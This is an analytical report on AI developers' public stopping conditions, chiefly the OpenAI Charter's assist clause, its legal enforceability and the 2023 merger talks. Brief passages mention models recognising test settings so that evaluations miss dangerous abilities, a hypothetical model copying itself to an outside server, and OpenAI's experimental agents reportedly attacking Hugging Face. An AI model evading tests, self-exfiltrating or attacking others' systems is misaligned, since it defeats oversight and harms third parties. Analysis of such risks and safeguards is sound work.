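# Stated conditions under which AI developers would stop, from the OpenAI Charter's assist clause onward

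## What a stopping condition is and how to test one

A stopping condition is a public statement by an AI developer of the form "if X happens, we will stop, pause, withhold or step aside". X, the trigger, may be an event, such as a security breach, or a finding, such as a test result suggesting that a model could help a novice build a weapon. In the assist clause of its 2018 Charter, one of the earliest stopping conditions, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. In September 2023 Anthropic published a scaling policy, which ties further training or release to tests for dangerous abilities and to the safeguards against them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that now have such a policy. Executives have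 also stated conditions in essays and interviews.

These companies are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time (frontier models). The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which is why there are few frontier developers and why each has a great deal of money at stake in its next model.

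### From training to release

A model goes through several stages, which often overlap. After collecting and cleaning data, the developer begins pre-training. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process text, images and sound, from which the model learns general patterns. Post-training then makes the resulting base model useful. Part of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs. Developers typically alternate this training with testing. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, deploys it, and continues to monitor and update it.

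A new model's first users are usually the company's own staff. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses a definition of internal deployment from earlier work, which covers systems open only to employees and perhaps a few outside experts. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that this period carries risks of its own, because internal models often have access to training infrastructure, code and security controls, and outsiders see very little of what goes on.

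A developer can stop at any of these points. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later ones, which restricts only one use of a finished model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic held back general release while its staff and a small set of cybersecurity partners had access. The assist clause goes further than any of these, since it would have OpenAI as a whole stop competing.

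### Why promise in advance, and why the promise is hard to keep

In the post announcing the third version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) explained what it had hoped to gain from the first by writing down in advance what would make it stop. A written rule would make safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, which would push its growing staff to build them in time. Anthropic also hoped that rivals might copy the policy. If a model did reach a dangerous level, the company could take its evidence to governments and other developers and ask them to act too. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

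Another reason to make a promise conditional is that it can win over people who disagree about the danger, as Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise scaling policies, argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who expect dangerous models next year can expect safeguards next year, and people who think such models will never come give up little beyond what it takes to run the tests.

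Promises also seem to reassure some employees. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong, claimed that people had made career decisions based on Anthropic's conditional pause. Someone replied that this was probably partly true but that people had offered few specifics. Written plans now matter legally too, because California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk and then follow their own plan. Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for what the plan contains.

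Most of these benefits start to arrive when the company makes the promise. Most of the cost arrives with the trigger, and by then a rival may be only weeks behind. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier companies described *Pacing the Frontier* (2026)

 as a response to the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that bears on every company and country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put the same worry in the terms of game theory: everyone might be safer slowing down together, yet whoever slows alone may lose. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary promises, in the long run, to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

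Developers have responded to this pressure by offering two kinds of pause: a unilateral pause, which a developer makes whatever its rivals do, and a conditional pause, which it makes only if rivals verifiably stop too. The difference can be small. Karnofsky suggested that early promises might include an escape clause, releasing the developer if a company that follows no such rules is close to building more capable models. A unilateral promise with that clause holds only while the developer has a comfortable lead over such companies. It still differs from a conditional pause because the developer has to stop unless it can point to such a rival, whereas a developer offering a conditional pause carries on until the others agree to stop.

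### Five questions

Medical researchers have long written stopping rules, and the rules vary a lot in quality. *Sequential bilateral accelerated theta burst stimulation in adolescents with suicidal ideation* (Yuruk, Ozger and colleagues, 2023), which describes a trial of magnetic brain stimulation in depressed adolescents, lists events that end the enrolment of new patients, including seizures in two participants. Anyone with the patient records can check whether that has happened. Patients already enrolled carry on, and the lead investigator has ten business days to consult the safety board and the US drug regulator. In the back-pain trial in *Physiotherapy informed by Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (PACT)*, the sponsor or chief investigator "may" end the trial early on new safety information or for other reasons given by an oversight body. Because this rule only permits stopping, it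 is hard to see how anyone could show that the team had broken it.

Five questions help to place an AI developer's promise on this range:

1. What is the trigger, and can an outsider observe it?
2. Who judges whether it has occurred?
3. What exactly stops?
4. What exits are there?
5. What allows a restart?

Even a precisely worded trigger can be hard to observe from inside the company. Karnofsky's worked example in the Carnegie Endowment primer is a model that gives a malicious novice a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Testers can't run the experiment that would settle whether a model does this, so they use laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, far more often, simple question sets that are easier than the real job. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the trigger, but doing well shows little. Anthropic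 reported this problem in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end.

Tests may also miss a dangerous ability because models distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, as Bengio and colleagues found. Outsiders are in an even worse position to judge, since the company runs most of the tests and chooses what to publish. Some triggers, such as a rival's product launch, avoid this problem because everyone can see them.

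Developers have mostly judged for themselves whether a stopping condition has been met, with little outside oversight. Clinical trials have stricter arrangements. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends a committee whose members have no continuing financial relationship with the trial's commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for their committee work. The committee follows a written charter that everyone has agreed, ideally before the first patient enrols, but it only makes recommendations to the sponsor. Under the guidance, it is usually appropriate to require less proof to end a trial early for harm than for benefit. The standard of proof matters for AI too, because if a developer promises to stop only once it has established that a model is dangerous, the kind of doubt Anthropic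 described favours continuing.

"We will pause" can refer to the next pre-training run, an RL run already under way, use by staff, or release to the public. A developer that withholds a model from customers while its own researchers still use it has kept a promise about release, though the public may well think the promise covered more. A commitment to pause development also may not cover models already on the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve scaling policies, reports that OpenAI commits to halting further development at critical capability levels but finds no provision for withdrawing models already in use.

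An exit is wording that lets the developer carry on even though the trigger has occurred. Karnofsky's escape clause is an explicit exit. Other exits depend on a verb or an adjective. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so xAI decides both what meets that standard and whether to act. A narrow trigger can also let a developer carry on. Meta's promise to stop development applies to models that "uniquely enable" a threat, so a danger that existing technology already poses might not count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave no company more than 50 percent for the strength of its commitment to halt, and eight of the twelve got 25 percent or less.

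A developer can also avoid a stopping condition by rewriting the policy instead of using one of its exits. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Readers who relied on the developer's own account of a revision would have missed 64 percent of the material changes on a strict count and 30 percent on a lenient one. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the imbalance is large enough that a fair number of coding errors would not eliminate it.

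One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought that a promise its maker can rewrite at any time clearly doesn't commit anyone to anything. Someone replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically. The timing of a revision probably matters more than whether one happens. A company that loosens a rule years before it could apply has publicly changed its mind, but loosening it when the triggering condition is close to being met is very close to breaking a promise.

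Conditions for resuming get less attention than conditions for stopping, but without them a developer could keep its promise by pausing for an afternoon. In Karnofsky's template, the developer resumes when it has the required safeguards in place. A calendar date or a fixed interval, like Anthropic's 14 days, is easier to check, but its passing doesn't show that the danger has gone. Another option is to require someone else's approval. In the trial protocol *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, two or more of the most serious safety alerts suspend enrolment, and the researchers need a university review board's approval to resume it.

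### Met, declared, acted on

A stopping condition can be "triggered" in three senses. It is *met* when the facts satisfy it, *declared* when the developer says publicly that it has been met, and *acted on* when the developer does what it promised.

Suppose a fictional company, Larch, promises to halt all training if one of its models can copy itself to an outside server without help, and to resume only when two outside reviewers have approved its security. In March a Larch model can do this, but it fails the test because the testers prompt it poorly. The condition is met, but nobody knows. In May better testers get the model to succeed, and Larch announces the result. But a rival is about to launch, so Larch lets an expensive training run finish. The condition is now met and declared, but Larch doesn't act on it until June, when it halts training. The following winter Larch halts again over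 an alarming result from a newer model, but the result turns out to come from a bug in the test. This time Larch has declared the condition met and acted on it, although it was never met.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a condition that someone might have written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this or nearly done so, but no company declared a trigger because none had made that promise. Anthropic, by contrast, applied its stricter safeguards when models came close to a threshold and it could not establish whether they had passed it.

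## The OpenAI Charter's assist clause: wording, origin and legal standing

OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab with no commercial arm when it published its Charter in 2018. The Charter is about a page long, and the assist clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI included the clause because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI "before we do", OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would be set out in "case-by-case agreements", but OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

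The reasoning seems to be that two projects close to building AGI could each gain a few weeks by cutting a safety test short, whereas if one drops out, the other has time to finish its tests and gets the first project's help. OpenAI could offer to stop competing and assist without giving up its purpose, because elsewhere in the Charter it counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps someone else build beneficial AGI.

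The assist clause works best when only two developers are competing. With four or five, the leader would still have several close rivals after OpenAI withdrew. The clause also requires nothing of OpenAI while OpenAI is ahead, and OpenAI meant to be ahead. It wrote in the next section that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the Charter. It describes the text as a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The person most closely tied to the assist clause is Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Amodei's notes show that he argued for the clause. The notes are one participant's account, and he is now a competitor. They are decent evidence that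 he pushed for the clause but weaker evidence that he wrote it.

### What the terms leave open

"Value-aligned" is the hardest term to define because OpenAI doesn't say whose values it means. The obvious candidates are the Charter's own, such as using AGI for the benefit of all and not concentrating power unduly. A commercial rival with large investors or a military programme might not share those values.

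"Safety-conscious" looks easier to satisfy. On a plain reading, a project qualifies if it takes safety seriously, even if it hasn't solved anything, and every developer with a scaling policy could claim to do that. A stricter reader would want evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI would have no duty to step aside if it thought the leading project was reckless, which is probably right, since helping a reckless project finish sooner would defeat the clause's purpose. But competitors often have low opinions of each other's safety work, and such an opinion is enough to keep the clause from applying.

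Whether a project "comes close" to AGI depends on what AGI means. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It's unclear whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the number of jobs or the wages people earn from them, so two people who see the same system do the same work could disagree about how close it is to AGI.

"Before we do" is ambiguous, and its meaning could decide whether the clause applies. Suppose a rival and OpenAI each have a 55 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years, and OpenAI got to that point a month earlier. If the phrase means "before OpenAI builds AGI", the rival has come close in time and OpenAI must stop competing and assist it. If it means "before OpenAI comes close", OpenAI got there first and has no obligation. The broader first meaning fits the clause's purpose better, because the second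 could stop the clause from applying in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about. But the broader meaning has the odd result that, if the rival had made the same promise, each company would have to stop competing and assist the other.

The "case-by-case agreements" need a willing partner, and a rival might not want OpenAI's researchers to have access to its most valuable secrets. OpenAI could still stop competing on its own, since nothing in the commitment makes stopping conditional on a signed agreement. But if OpenAI held that its duty began only once the two sides had agreed on terms, a slow negotiation would let it keep competing.

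The two-year figure is only an example. OpenAI wrote that a "typical" trigger "might" be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so it could choose a different number without contradicting the Charter.

### Working the example trigger

If a rival has the same chance p of reaching AGI each year until it succeeds, its chance of failing two years running is (1 − p)². Its chance of succeeding within two years is then 1 − (1 − p)², which exceeds one half when p is above 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent a year.

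If a forecaster gives the rival a 25 percent chance of success each year, its two-year chance is 44 percent and OpenAI carries on. At 35 percent a year, the two-year chance is 58 percent and OpenAI steps aside. Ten percentage points is a small disagreement for a question this uncertain, and nobody could show which forecaster was right before the two years were up. It would be hard even afterwards, because a single success or failure is compatible with both estimates. If OpenAI averaged the two results, it would get about 51 percent and would step aside by a margin of one percentage point.

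The annual chance needn't be constant either. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development might give the rival a 20 percent chance of succeeding this year and, if it hasn't, a 40 percent chance next year. The chance over the two years is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 52 percent, which meets the trigger even though this person's estimate for the coming year is lower than that of the forecaster at 25 percent.

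The clause is also a poor fit for a crowded field, because it applies to a single project. If four rivals each had a 25 percent chance of building AGI each year, each would have about a 44 percent chance over two years, too low to meet the example trigger. If their chances were independent, the probability that all four would fail is 0.5625⁴, or about 10 percent, so the chance that at least one would succeed is about 90 percent. That figure is too high, because rivals use similar chips and learn from each other's ideas, so their successes would tend to come together. Still, unless their chances are almost perfectly correlated, AGI could be more likely than not within two years while no single rival passes one half. A close race between many companies is more dangerous than the one OpenAI described in 2018, and it is less likely to meet the example trigger.

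### The clause against the five questions

The trigger is a forecast about another organisation's research, so outsiders can't observe it, and OpenAI can't observe it very well either. A rival's released models give some evidence, but its best work may be months from release.

OpenAI doesn't say who makes the forecast or judges the rival's values. The promise uses "we", so presumably OpenAI judges for itself, but "we" could mean the chief executive, the company's board or the nonprofit's board. The clause also sets no date for considering the question, so OpenAI might never make the forecast.

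The clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with the project it would assist. In 2018, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell, competing mostly meant doing research. Today, stopping could mean ending the next training run, taking ChatGPT off the market, or both. OpenAI might also argue that it could keep competing with everyone else. The duty to assist is equally open to interpretation, since lending a few researchers and handing over every data centre would both be assistance.

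OpenAI's main ways out of the commitment are the adjectives "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", the narrow reading of "before we do", and the word "might". The clause also has no rule for when OpenAI may resume competing. If the rival's chance of success fell from 55 percent to 40 percent, perhaps because a big training run had failed, OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether it was free to compete again. It might no longer be able to after handing over staff and know-how.

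The clause's vagueness has a reasonable defence. In 2018 OpenAI couldn't know who its rivals would be or what a nearly finished AGI would look like, and a precise trigger written then might fit today's industry badly. This is a weaker defence for leaving the wording unchanged since.

### The 2019 company and Microsoft's veto

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money, capping what investors could earn and leaving the nonprofit in control. The company's operating agreement placed its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's later restructuring, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about this structure. It argued that the structure made adherence to the Charter legally enforceable, and that the attorneys general were the ones who could enforce it.

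Microsoft's investment that year may have weakened the clause in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account of the negotiations. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied the provision existed, and Amodei then read it aloud to him. Altman has said he doesn't remember the confrontation.

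Amodei's alarm makes sense if stepping aside means merging. The clause is commonly called "merge and assist," but the Charter's text doesn't mention merging. A veto over mergers would block the most complete form of assistance, and the investor holding it would have a lot to lose if OpenAI stopped competing. The veto wouldn't by itself stop OpenAI from ending its own training runs or lending out its researchers.

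OpenAI continued to cite the clause as evidence of its good incentives. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and the cap on shareholders' returns as two ways the company had tried to align its structure with a good outcome. The two support each other, because investors with capped returns have less to lose if the company stops competing. The 2025 restructuring kept the clause but removed the cap.

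### What the 2025 agreements require

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business. Not For Private Gain, in a table comparing the structures, lists the assist commitment as absent "by default" from the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would remain in control, following discussions with his office and Delaware's. Both attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead in October, with conditions.

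Under paragraph 4 of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of those conditions is that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". People often describe this as a duty to adopt the Charter, but the paragraph directly requires the company only to publish it. The reference to using the principles is in a subordinate clause that describes the document. California could fairly argue that this clause is also a promise, because the memorandum presents the whole list as representations that OpenAI will implement and on which the attorney general relied.

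Delaware's version is stronger, at least as summarized. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured before agreeing not to object. One is that the PBC will be "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the mission.

Neither of these passages mentions the assist clause, which they cover only as part of the Charter, and the California memorandum does little to protect the Charter's wording. The nonprofit must approve six kinds of action by the PBC in writing, including any change to the mission or to the corporate governance guidelines. It must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes. Neither list includes changes to the Charter. The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify California three weeks before moving its headquarters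 out of the state, but not before editing the assist clause. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not cover an edit to a statement of principles like the Charter.

This gap is easy to miss because lawyers also call a company's certificate of incorporation its charter. The California notice rule covers changes to the "PBC Delaware charter", meaning the certificate and not the 2018 Charter. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article on the restructuring, likewise means the certificate when it reports that "the charter for OpenAI's new PBC" contains some of the new protections.

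No court has had to decide whether OpenAI could satisfy the memorandum by publishing a Charter without the assist clause. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't reproduce the text. California would probably argue that the parties meant the Charter as it stood in October 2025. OpenAI could reply that the paragraph on the mission fixes the text "as currently codified", while the paragraph on the Charter has no such wording. California's argument seems better, because otherwise OpenAI could publish anything at that address and the promise would give the state nothing. An edit would be easy to spot, since ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds an independent copy of the Charter that includes the assist clause.

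### Did OpenAI delete the clause?

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles that "guide our work": democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause isn't among them. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This suggests that OpenAI might pause, and might cooperate with rivals during the pause. But Altman doesn't say what would trigger a pause, and nothing in the passage would require OpenAI to stop competing.

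Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", and others wrote that the company had deleted the clause. In *OpenAI redefines its mission*, heise online more carefully described a shift of focus since the 2018 Charter and a stronger emphasis on economic benefits.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the assist clause intact, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found it there again in September. Altman's post doesn't mention the Charter, so it doesn't repeal it. He also promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI replaced the Charter with the April principles, it broke that promise the same day by not saying so.

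The reports had some basis, though. OpenAI now has two sets of principles online and presents both as guiding its work. It uses the newer set when addressing policymakers. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, listed Altman's five and left out the Charter. The California memorandum obliges the PBC to publish the Charter, so it would have to stay online even if OpenAI's leaders had privately given up on the assist clause. Its presence there is therefore weak evidence that they mean to follow it.

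### Who could enforce it

In practice, outside enforcement falls to two state officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Only the California attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement, so a rival that thought OpenAI should step aside couldn't enforce it. A member of the public is in a similar position. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

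California can take disputes under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state would have a simple case if OpenAI took the Charter offline, but a harder one if OpenAI left it up and ignored the assist clause. It would first have to persuade a judge that "the principles the PBC will use" is a binding promise, then prove that some rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, even though OpenAI never promised to use any particular threshold. Even a win might not achieve much, since a court would struggle to order one company to help another on terms that neither had agreed to.

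California has sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws over a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. A similar argument might conceivably work against a company that kept advertising a promise it didn't intend to keep, and the state wouldn't have to prove that any rival was near AGI. But it would need evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended, which is hard to get.

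Inside OpenAI, the nonprofit's board has the most direct power because it appoints and can remove the PBC's directors, so it could replace any who refused to honour the clause. But the two boards have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but neither agreement expressly lets it order the company to assist a competitor.

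Whether OpenAI would step aside for a rival may depend heavily on whether it classifies the decision as a safety issue. Both agreements require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". The directors could therefore weigh the cost to investors, the most obvious reason for refusing, only if stepping aside were a question of business strategy. The clause's place under "Long-term safety" in the Charter and the reason OpenAI gave for the clause both favour treating the decision as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues".

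Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that any of these structures matter much. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three, despite their different legal forms, put money first when it conflicts with their mission. If she is right, OpenAI is unlikely to honour the assist clause whatever the agreements require, because doing so would mean a bigger financial sacrifice than almost any of its other published commitments.

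### The unanswered request

The California memorandum also requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first report, including the assist clause. It asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. The coalition rated OpenAI compliant with the duty to publish the Charter, but noted that the company had given "little public indication" of how it now regards the commitment.

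OpenAI had published no mission report when the coalition wrote, and none appears to have come out as of early December 2026, though the restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October. OpenAI may not be late, because "at least annually" doesn't fix a date for the first report. The memorandum also doesn't require the report to discuss the Charter, so OpenAI could publish one that demonstrates progress toward the mission without answering the question about the assist clause.

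## Whether the assist clause has ever been triggered

OpenAI has discussed merging with a safety-minded rival at least once, and the assist clause doesn't seem to have come up. The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and that weekend the remaining directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about combining the two companies under Anthropic's management.

### The 2023 merger talks

Accounts differ on who started the talks. The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, citing a person with direct knowledge, reported that OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei, partly to persuade him to replace Altman as chief executive. Amodei quickly turned the job down. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the talks, testified in October 2025 that he didn't know whether his fellow director Helen Toner contacted Anthropic or Anthropic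 contacted her. But he described the merger as Anthropic's proposal (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei on the call, excited about the idea but worried about practical obstacles, and said the discussions were extremely brief.

Sutskever opposed the merger. He recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes a post in which Toner wrote that she hadn't made the call happen and that she disagreed with his memory of the other directors' views.

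Sutskever and Toner both later testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Sutskever confirmed the meeting with Anthropic. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a machine-written summary of an AOL report, Toner testified that a late-night call had covered a merger with Amodei in charge, and that she saw it as one of several difficult options. The summary shouldn't be relied on for exact wording, but it is consistent with the other evidence. The witnesses disagree about who wanted the merger but agree that the directors discussed it.

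Nobody cites the clause in the deposition's exchange about the merger. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had opposed the merger, and he answered that he just didn't want to. Press reports of the trial don't seem to mention any witness citing the clause either, though reporters could have missed a passing reference in three weeks of testimony.

Toner came closest to the clause's reasoning in November 2023, when OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The clause rests on the same idea, that the mission can succeed without OpenAI. But Toner was responding to a threat from the executives, not assessing how close a rival was to AGI. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she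 would be right, but that he definitely didn't think she was at the time.

The facts didn't fit the trigger anyway. Nobody in these accounts claimed that Anthropic, a two-year-old startup, was close to AGI, let alone that it would more likely than not build it by the end of 2025. Nor did the directors fire Altman because they thought OpenAI should stop competing. Toner said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing its work (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). At the trial, she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). The board needed a new chief executive, and the candidate it had in mind already ran Anthropic.

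The episode suggests that the clause would be hard to carry out. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. If the directors had merged OpenAI with Anthropic, many of OpenAI's researchers might have moved to Microsoft and kept competing from there. In that case, Anthropic would have gained a company without many of the people who made it valuable, and the number of competitors would have stayed the same. To honour the clause, a board would probably have to win over the staff first.

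### The argument that OpenAI should "surrender the race"

In March 2026 a blog post argued that the trigger had already occurred. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the main premises were that Altman's predictions had shortened to put AGI roughly two years away and that OpenAI's best models trailed Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards. The argument also depends on at least one of those rivals being value-aligned and safety-conscious. If OpenAI is two years from AGI and such a rival is ahead of it, then the rival is less than two years away and OpenAI should stop competing.

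It seems fair to hold OpenAI to its chief executive's forecast, although Altman raises money partly on the prospect of AGI and so has a reason to make it sound near. But the forecast only just reaches the Charter's example figure, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If "two years" means that OpenAI has a 50 percent chance of success within 24 months, and the chance is the same in every month until it succeeds, then a rival one month ahead has the chance that OpenAI would have over 25 months, which is 1 − 0.5^(25/24), or about 51 percent. A rival one month behind has about 49 percent. With a two-year forecast, the argument therefore depends heavily on whether the leaderboard puts the rival ahead of OpenAI.

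A leaderboard can't support that claim. LM Arena, probably the best known, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into ratings, where a 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent. These ratings measure which chat answers people like. The Charter defines AGI by performance on economically valuable work, and a model can win votes with a friendlier tone without getting better at a week-long accounting task.

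OpenAI's management seems to have treated the ranking and AGI as separate goals. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) reports that Altman set AGI aside for a time to deal with competition, and wanted OpenAI "at the top of things like LM arena". *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes the eight-week "code red" that he declared to fend off Google. If eight weeks of effort might be enough to change the order, the order is weak evidence of who will build AGI first. If the clause applied whenever a rival took first place, OpenAI could have to stop competing and then start again several times a year.

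Leaderboards also mostly leave out models that the public can't use. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model, more powerful than its newest product, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A company can therefore be behind on a public ranking but ahead when unreleased models are counted, or the reverse.

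On the narrow reading of "before we do", a rival must come close to AGI before OpenAI comes close, and a small lead on a chat ranking can't show that. On the broader reading, the rival only has to come close before OpenAI builds AGI, so it doesn't need a lead. The post's argument would have been stronger if it had relied on the broader reading and dropped the leaderboard. But with a two-year forecast, a rival even slightly behind OpenAI falls just short of the Charter's example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

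The remaining premise is about the rivals' values and attitude to safety, which OpenAI would presumably judge for itself. Anthropic is the more natural candidate of the two, and some of the best evidence about it comes from its own staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

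Hubinger's post is good evidence that Anthropic is "safety-conscious" if the term means taking the danger seriously, but no developer qualifies if it means knowing how to deal with the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same week that "no lab" had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI could cite that view as a reason not to assist Anthropic, but the clause is meant to give a careful developer time to find a solution, so requiring one first would defeat its purpose.

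The post therefore doesn't prove that the assist clause required OpenAI to stop competing and start assisting in March. The leaderboard is its weakest evidence, and its conclusion became easier to defend after Altman shortened his forecast.

### What OpenAI's leaders said later in 2026

Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that by September Altman was predicting OpenAI would have something he would call AGI running internally by the end of the year. Tech Trenches, citing Axios, reported that Brockman ended the 3 September launch briefing for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

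If, as these statements suggest, OpenAI has a better-than-even chance of success within four months, then a rival following the same path 18 months behind has a better-than-even chance within 22 months. That is two months inside the Charter's example figure of two years. On this forecast, any company less than about 20 months behind OpenAI would meet the figure, so it hardly distinguishes between frontier developers. If "before we do" means "before OpenAI builds AGI", the rival doesn't need to be ahead of OpenAI.

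The same forecast also implies an end date for the clause. The promise seems to lapse once OpenAI has built AGI, because no other project can then come close to building it first. But the Charter has no procedure for deciding when OpenAI has built AGI. Brockman's greeting was not a formal finding, and Altman's phrase, a system he "would call AGI", leaves the decision to him.

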